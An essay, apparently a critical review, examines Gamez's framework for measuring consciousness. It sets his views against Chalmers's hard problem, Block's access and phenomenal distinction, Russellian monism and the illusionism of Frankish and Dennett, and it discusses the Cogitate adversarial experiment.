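The book's last chapter, *Conclusion* (2018), lists the views that researchers can hold within the framework. They can be physicalists or epiphenomenalists, who think that experience accompanies brain activity but has no effect on it. They cannot be panpsychists, who think that all matter is conscious, or dualists of the usual kind, who think that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. A2 excludes panpsychism because, if all matter is conscious, there is experience in a brain whose owner lies still and, by Gamez's rules, counts as reporting none. A5 excludes the usual kind of dualism because a mind that made neurons fire would have to give them energy or momentum from outside the physical world.

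Neither exclusion depends on evidence, and the procedure may not need them. A panpsychist could say that the electrons in a sleeping brain have constant experiences that aren't the sleeper's. This constant background wouldn't stop anyone from finding out what changes when the sleeper wakes up. In an endnote, Gamez allows a possible exception to A2 for unreportable consciousness that doesn't interfere with the search for correlates. The exclusion matters because a Russellian monist could say that what is inside Gamez's black boxes is experience.

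Dualism is an odder case, because if a non-physical mind acted on neurons, experience would straightforwardly cause reports, and there would be no puzzle about how reports can be about experience. Gamez adopts causal closure because physicists generally assume that energy, momentum and electric charge are conserved. This is a good reason, but it doesn't come from the needs of measurement.

Gamez's framework permits physicalism, although he calls it "absurd" to identify experiences with brain states. He rules out theories on which the right computation or information is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. He argues that what a system computes depends on how somebody uses or interprets it, whereas a person's consciousness doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. This excludes many functionalists, most of whom consider themselves physicalists. So the framework is neutral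 about whether an experience is identical to its physical correlate or merely accompanies it, but not about several other questions.

Researchers can make progress with less agreement than Gamez asks for. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate Consortium tested two rival theories on predictions that supporters of both had agreed in advance. Global workspace theorists think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex central to this. Integrated information theorists identify consciousness with a kind of unified causal structure, which they expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners or with electrodes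 inside the skull. The results challenged both theories. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theorists had predicted, but the lasting synchronisation they expected there was missing. The prefrontal cortex carried information about only some features of the pictures, and mostly lacked the burst of activity that workspace theorists expected when a picture disappeared. Supporters of integrated information theory attribute a little consciousness to some very simple systems, which brings them close to the panpsychists whom Gamez excludes. The experimenters could test what the theory implies about human brains without settling whether such systems are conscious.

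### Can reports be about something that doesn't cause them?

Gamez has changed his mind about how experience and reports are connected. In his thesis, he rejected dualism, epiphenomenalism and physicalism in favour of a search for correlates. He rejected dualism because nobody had a plausible or testable account of how a separate mind could act on the brain, and physicalism because he thought no arrangement of matter would ever amount to redness. His "fatal" objection to epiphenomenalism was that it makes talking about experience impossible. He imagined a man who looks at an apple but has the experience of a banana. If experience has no effect on the brain, the man will still say "apple", and even if he noticed the mismatch, he could never tell anyone.

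By the 2010 lecture, Gamez was calling epiphenomenalism "philosophical nonsense". He argued that the word "consciousness" becomes meaningless if physical events alone make people say it. But he also accepted causal closure, so he concluded that the spoken words "I am conscious of the apple" have two complete sets of causes, one physical and one conscious, which philosophers call overdetermination. He admitted that this was "highly problematic", but found it very difficult to see how a science of consciousness could do without it. He compared it to the way a physical system has causes at different levels of description. When a car knocks a man down, the atoms in its bumper also knock him down, but there is only one collision. The comparison works for the car because the car is made of the atoms, but it would work for experience only if experience were a higher-level description of the brain,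 and that view is a kind of physicalism.

In the 2018 book, Gamez adopts a stricter idea of causation from the philosopher Phil Dowe, on which one thing acts on another only by exchanging a conserved quantity such as energy or momentum. A moving car knocks a man over by giving him momentum, while the temperature of its engine, which moves at the same speed, plays no part in knocking him over. On this definition, a non-physical experience can't cause speech because it has no energy or momentum to give. The CC set causes the report, and the experience is only statistically connected to both. Gamez had called this view nonsense eight years earlier, but the book permits it.

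This answers half of his old objection, since consciousness can then be measured without causing anything. Forecasters can learn about a coming storm from a falling barometer, though neither causes the other, because both depend on air pressure. In the same way, a report can carry information about an experience if both go with the same brain state. A3 also deals with part of the banana problem, since it prevents the same brain state from going with an experience of an apple today and of a banana tomorrow.

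His objection in 2010, however, was about meaning. People can use a barometer to forecast storms because they have seen both the instrument and the weather. But only the speaker can compare his words with his experience, and his brain also produces his statement that they match. If he would have spoken the same words without any experience, it is hard to see what makes them about experience. In an endnote, Gamez explains how a brain could learn to produce the sound "red" when certain light reaches the eye, but not how the word refers to an experience. Gamez could answer the objection by identifying the experience with the CC set, which does cause the report, but he leaves open whether they are identical, so his 2018 view doesn't fully answer it.

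An experiment could count against A6. In 1985 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet reported that people became aware of deciding to move only after their brains had begun to prepare the movement. If the correlates of an experience always appeared after the brain had begun preparing the report, they couldn't have triggered the report. Gamez accepts that the framework "should be rejected as flawed" in that case.

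### Where reports run out

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and action. He argues that people may experience more than they have access to. His best-known evidence comes from an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four letters, though they said they had seen them all. But when a tone played just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in any row. Block concludes that they experienced more letters than they could report.

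This example does not refute A2, because A2 requires only that people *could* report each part of an experience, and Sperling's subjects could report any row he chose. Gamez's method of asking about one detail at a time works similarly.

Block's harder case is experience that a person couldn't report however they were questioned. He discusses a stroke patient known as G.K. who, when shown pictures on both sides, says he sees only the one on the right. When the left picture is a face, it still strongly activates an area of his brain that normally responds when people see faces. Block asks how anyone could know whether G.K. has an experience of the face that he can't report. Gamez could reply that a damaged brain isn't a platinum standard system, but the same question arises about unreported activity in healthy brains.

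His actual reply, in an endnote, is much harsher. Gamez says that because such experience never appears in reports, everything Block has ever said about it is "meaningless or false". This is too quick, because cosmologists talk sensibly about galaxies whose light will never reach us, using theories they tested on nearer ones. Gamez himself describes a similar inference in a note, and if it makes sense, so does Block's question. Suppose a brain contains two identical structures, and only one of them is connected to speech and movement. Researchers who have learned from reportable cases that this kind of structure goes with experience might deduce that the brain contains a second, unreportable consciousness. This would contradict A2, although they needed A2 to find the correlate.

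Gamez is more careful in *Conclusion*. To disprove A2, he writes, someone would have to show that some experiences can't be reported. But because they can't be reported, nobody can prove whether they exist. So no experiment could test the assumption, yet it affects which theories researchers can compare. Rosseinsky (2015), in *The measurement of consciousness*, a comment on Gamez's 2014 paper of the same name, argues that people can't fully report some details of their experience, and that a framework that assumes they can is unable to address some of the field's central controversies. An obvious example is the dispute between Block and those who equate consciousness with access, which the assumption can't help to settle because it takes one side's answer for granted.

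For a similar reason, claims about conscious machines can't be checked. Gamez calls them "deductions", meaning consequences of a c-theory for systems whose experience nobody can measure, which also include bats and severed heads. One c-theory might link consciousness to a firing pattern alone, and another to the same pattern together with the fluid that surrounds every human brain. Both would fit all the human data, but they would have different implications for a robot with the pattern and no fluid. The robot's testimony can't show which is right, because nobody has assumed that it is a platinum standard system. Gamez thinks researchers could at best become confident that a machine is conscious, never that it isn't, since its experience might depend on materials that human brains lack. He suggests that nobody should switch off an artificial intelligence if any reliable c-theory implies that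 it is conscious, though he concedes that the most reliable theory might imply that phones and toasters are conscious too.

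## How the position compares with Chalmers and with the illusionists

Chalmers thinks there is a "great divide" in the study of consciousness between people who think that explaining what the brain does will explain everything and people who think experience will still need explaining. He reports from informal surveys that the second group is two or three times as large as the first. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he puts himself in the second group and writes that we are surer of conscious experience than of anything else in the world. Gamez goes at least as far. He would sooner "jettison the entire edifice of science" than give up his belief that he can describe his consciousness.

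Gamez also opens his chapter on measurement by quoting Chalmers, who says that nobody has a consciousness meter. Researchers therefore need "bridging principles", adopted before any experiment, for deciding which systems are conscious and what they are conscious of. Gamez's assumptions A1 to A6 largely serve this purpose. Neither man disputes causal closure, and both expect the science of consciousness to arrive at basic laws that link experience to the physical world.

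### Does experience "arise" from the brain?

In an endnote, Gamez grants that his c-theories resemble Chalmers's psychophysical laws, but mentions two differences. He suspends judgement about some of the metaphysical theories, whereas Chalmers argues for a form of dualism. Gamez also describes the relationship between experiences and physical states as symmetrical, and doesn't say that experience arises from physical processes.

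Gamez and Chalmers differ less over symmetry than it seems. In the passage Gamez quotes, Chalmers calls his laws "supervenience laws". Experience supervenes on the brain if it can't differ unless the brain differs too. Gamez points out in another note that this is not a causal relation, and he assumes supervenience in A3. He doesn't assume the reverse, and allows that one experience might go with several physical states. If the brightness of a point of light depended on the combined firing rate of two neurons, for example, rates of 5 and 15 spikes per second would go with the same brightness as rates of 10 and 10. A researcher could calculate the brightness from the rates, but could infer only the total of 20 from the brightness. Gamez can still object to the word "arises", which suggests that the physical comes first, but experiments must settle whether the mapping is symmetrical.

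The two disagree more sharply about what the laws connect. Chalmers holds that any system with the right functional organisation has the same sort of experience, whatever it is made of, and suggests the most basic law may link experience to information. Gamez rules out both kinds of theory and looks for patterns in particular materials. If engineers copied a brain in silicon, the copy would have the same experiences as the original under Chalmers's laws but might have none under one of Gamez's c-theories, and by Gamez's rules no experiment could settle which is right.

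### An argument without pictures

Chalmers wants new laws because he thinks the existing kind of explanation can't account for experience. His argument in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2003) has two premises. The first is that physical accounts explain at most structure and function, meaning how things are arranged in space and time and what they do to produce behaviour. The second is that explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness. It follows that no physical account can explain consciousness. To conclude that consciousness is not physical, he also needs the premise that whatever physical accounts can't explain isn't physical.

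The premise about consciousness is the controversial one. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers defends it by a comparison with genes. If a biologist explains how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, anyone who complains that she hasn't explained how DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word, because a gene is just something that does that job. Chalmers thinks it is no such mistake to hear how the brain discriminates, combines and reports information and still ask why any of this comes with experience. He applies the same test to Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that brain oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might explain how the brain combines an object's colour and shape, but not why doing so comes with experience.

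Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on picturing a grey brain, so Gamez's diagnosis doesn't apply to it. Gamez even supports its premise about physical accounts when he quotes Russell's view that physicists can discover only mathematical properties. And if the link between brain and experience is brute, then no physical account explains it, as Chalmers concludes. Gamez denies only that this is a difficulty for science. But Chalmers isn't asking for anything deeper than basic laws either. He counts a theory that takes experience as basic and states its laws as a possible solution to the hard problem. Chalmers could therefore accept a successful c-theory as a solution, while Gamez could cite the same theory as a reason for saying that there was nothing to solve.

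Gamez and Chalmers seem further apart on zombies, but Gamez's assumption A3 leaves room for them. Chalmers argues that a world physically identical to ours but without experience is conceivable and therefore possible, so consciousness must be something additional to the physical. Gamez distrusts arguments from imagination, but by "conceivable" Chalmers means that no contradiction comes to light even on reflection, which doesn't require a mental picture. Gamez limits A3 to the natural laws of "our current universe", and says researchers needn't assume that the physical facts make experience necessary in any stronger sense. Chalmers likewise thinks that zombies are probably impossible under our laws of nature but possible under some others. A physicalist has to deny that they are possible under any laws, and Gamez doesn't.

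Gamez comes closest to answering Chalmers in a note about bats. He writes that there is no philosophical problem about deducing a formal description of a bat's experience from a description of its physical state, but that we can't turn our own bubble of experience into a bat's. The same reasoning can be applied to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room and never seen red. With a good c-theory, Mary could work out the formal description of seeing red before she left the room. Gamez could then say, as some physicalists do, that when she first sees a tomato she gains an ability to imagine red and learns no new fact. But her deduction needs the c-theory, and if its laws are brute, she couldn't have derived it from the physical facts. In that case her deduction doesn't refute Chalmers, who claimed that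 nobody can deduce the truths about experience from the physical truths alone.

John DeBrota and Christian List give a more recent version of the problem in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. When List looks at a beige computer screen, it is true for everyone that Christian List is seeing a beige screen at that time. But "I am seeing a beige screen" is true only from his perspective. They argue that scientists normally explain impersonal facts and can't explain first-personal ones in the same way. On their view, Chalmers's remedy also falls short because he adds experience to the world's contents but still describes those contents impersonally.

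A c-theory has the same limitation. It might specify the experience that goes with each of eight billion brains without specifying which of those experiences is mine. Most philosophers would reply that this leaves nothing out, because "I" just refers to someone the theory already includes. A "you are here" arrow helps a map reader, but it doesn't represent an extra feature of the landscape. But if DeBrota and List are right, even a complete set of Gamez's brute regularities would leave something out, and practice at imagining brains wouldn't help.

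### Is the brain really colourless?

Some physicalists accept a permanent gap in our explanations but deny a corresponding gap in nature. They hold that an experience of red is a brain state, although nobody could work this out from a description of the brain. Gamez calls this identity absurd, objecting that experience is colourful and the physical brain is invisible.

"Invisible" here can mean either that the physical brain never appears in anyone's experience or that it has no colour. Gamez argues for the first, but then writes that the physical world "has none of the secondary qualities", which he can't know if physical things are black boxes.

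His argument that honey can't be both sweet and bitter doesn't establish it either, because the argument doesn't apply to the tasters' brains. Two people taste the same honey, but by A3 each brain state goes with only one taste. Sweetness can therefore belong to the state of Gamez's brain and bitterness to the state of Zampano's without contradiction.

Physicists can say what an electron does, such as how strongly it repels another electron, but not what it is in itself. We seem to know the inner nature of only one thing, our own experience. Russellian monists propose that experience, or something simpler that underlies it, is the inner nature of the things physicists describe. On this view, a surgeon finds no red in her patient's brain because she knows that brain only through the light it reflects into her eyes. The patient doesn't need such signals to know his experience of red, because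 that experience is part of what the surgeon is looking at.

If this is even possible, Gamez has no good reason to call the identity absurd. Russellian monism would also help him explain how people can talk about their experiences. If experience is the inner nature of the CC set, it takes part in passing on energy and momentum and can cause reports without breaking causal closure. A2 excludes the version in which electrons have their own experiences, but not one in which their inner nature is something simpler.

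Not knowing what matter is like in itself leaves room for this view but is not evidence for it. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, objects that those who make experience intrinsic to matter can keep it causally effective only by making all physical causation experiential. They also have to explain how tiny experiences could add up to one person watching a sunset. Gamez touches on this in a note about a "spark of consciousness embedded in matter", where he says we could imagine the spark but would have difficulty imagining how it relates to other experiences. The difficulty goes beyond imagination, because a million separate experiences don't obviously make one large one. Gamez would do better to say that he doesn't know whether experiences are brain states, a question his framework already leaves open.

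### What illusionists deny

Illusionists such as Frankish deny that experiences have phenomenal properties, the felt qualities that philosophers call qualia. They try to explain why experiences seem to have these properties, which Frankish calls the illusion problem. He compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Someone who sees a spoon bend could posit a psychic force, look for a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Frankish recommends the third approach for consciousness.

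Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of illusionism, compares consciousness to a computer desktop. There are no folders inside the machine, but people can control it by dragging pictures of folders. Dennett thinks that what we seem to find when we look inward is a similar simplification of what the brain is doing. Nobody sits inside the head watching the display, and the illusion consists in our judgements and reactions.

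Illusionists agree that people see colours and suffer pain, although Frankish (2024) notes in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* that some people take them to deny that consciousness exists at all. A person in pain really is in a state that seizes their attention and makes them want it to stop. According to Frankish, introspection represents such effects together as one simple feel.

Gamez's endnotes discuss Dennett without using the word "illusionism", so any comparison with the illusionists is a reconstruction. Gamez and the illusionists have a fair amount in common. Gamez traces the concept of consciousness to seventeenth-century physics, and Frankish allows that people may pick up the concept of a phenomenal property from their culture. Both accept that reports have physical causes. Both also cite change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes in a scene, as evidence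 that we see less than we think. Gamez also quotes Dennett to support his point that the brain needn't use space to represent space.

Dennett criticises the idea of a "Cartesian Theatre", an inner stage on which experiences appear before a spectator. Gamez's bubble of experience is not such a theatre, since on his account it has no spectator. Frankish faces a similar question about who the illusion is for. He answers that no inner observer has to be deceived, because many unintelligent parts of the brain share the work of reacting.

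Gamez disagrees with Dennett's "multiple drafts" view, which holds that the brain produces and revises several partial versions of events, none of which is *the* stream of consciousness. He finds Dennett's arguments unconvincing and proposes a test. If Dennett is right, Gamez says, researchers will be unable to get systematic, stable measurements of consciousness.

This test wouldn't decide much. Unstable measurements might only mean that subjects don't return to the same state between trials, which Gamez expects anyway. Stable measurements wouldn't refute Dennett either, because the same question asked at the same moment might produce the same draft every time. A hundred consistent answers to Gamez's yes-or-no questions could describe one experience, as he assumes, or a hundred drafts, each produced by a different question.

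### Explaining the reports away

Illusionists can use Gamez's account of reports to argue against him. If physical causes fully explain what people say and believe about a non-physical experience, these reports and beliefs give us no reason to think it exists. Similarly, if we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning UFOs, their belief gives us no reason to think there are any. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Frankish credits a version of it to Chalmers, who doesn't accept the conclusion. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers calls such arguments the best ones for illusionism and says that if he were a materialist, he would be an illusionist.

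Gamez grants, in A5 and A6, that reports have purely physical causes. He could reply that these causes are still connected with experience, because the CC set that makes someone say "I see red" also accompanies the experience of red. But he assumes this connection and says nobody can prove it. A UFO enthusiast who learned that marsh gas causes the sightings could likewise assume that a UFO accompanies every cloud of marsh gas.

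Chalmers and Gamez would both answer that they don't infer their own experience from their reports. Chalmers says we are directly acquainted with it. Frankish replies that we have to represent what we are acquainted with in order to say or think anything about it, and representations can be wrong. This objection is a bigger problem for Gamez than for Chalmers, because Gamez refuses to give up the belief that he can *describe* his experience.

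When he discusses replacing neurons with chips, Gamez also admits that someone could lose half of their visual experience without noticing. Such a person would be as certain as Gamez that they could describe their experience. If Gamez replies that his own brain is normal, he is relying on his assumption about normal brains and not on his certainty.

The debunking argument works only if experience is something other than the physical causes of the reports. If an experience is the CC set, or the inner nature of the CC set, then it causes the reports, and a full explanation of them would include it. Gamez therefore has a good reason to want the identity he calls absurd. Frankish has another argument for physicalists who accept that identity. He says that when a property resists physical explanation and shows up only from one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.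 This rule is sensible for bent spoons, but Chalmers would say that we can't be wrong about whether we have experiences in the way we can be wrong about spoons.

### Can physics rest on an illusion?

Gamez could also argue that illusionists undermine their own evidence. If people infer the physical world from colours and sounds in experience, illusionists who trust physics seem to be rejecting the evidence physicists started from. Tartaglia makes this objection in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, although he is himself an illusionist who rejects physicalism. He imagines scholars discovering that a book central to a thousand years of Egyptology is completely unreliable, which would force them to doubt much of what they believed about ancient Egypt. He thinks physicalist illusionists should doubt physics for the same reason.

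Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, replies that illusionists don't regard experience as completely unreliable. Someone who judges that a red postbox is in front of them can be right, if "red" refers to how the surface reflects light, even if they are wrong to think that the experience has a reddish feel. He says that our senses evolved to track features of the world, and that scientists have since learned more about those features. They could correct some of the beliefs they began with, and this is a problem only for people who think knowledge needs a foundation that can never be revised.

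Frankish is right about this. Gamez's computer-driven car can stay on the road whether or not it experiences the road. Likewise, a physicist reading a dial only needs to be in one state when the needle points to 3 and another when it points to 4. The inference to a physical world depends on the information in those states, and illusionists accept that sensory states carry information.

Tartaglia has another objection, which this doesn't answer. When he closes his eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch, he is inclined to judge that there is one. Physicalist illusionists say there is no such patch, in his brain or anywhere else. They can say what causes his judgement, but he thinks they leave him with no rational basis for it. Frankish can accept this because he thinks the judgement is mistaken, but Gamez can't, because he would keep this kind of judgement rather than the science that conflicts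 with it. Chalmers says that arguments across this divide often end in "table pounding", and neither side has a further argument here that the other must accept.

An illusionist could run Gamez's experiments without changing them. Dennett imagines anthropologists who study a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. They record what the believers say about him and stay neutral about what lies behind the myth. Dennett recommends treating people's reports of their experience the same way. If a woman reports a point of red light while an electrode records one of her neurons, Dennett and Gamez could use the same equation to link her report to the neuron's firing rate. Gamez would take the equation to be about her experience, and Dennett about what she believes she is experiencing.
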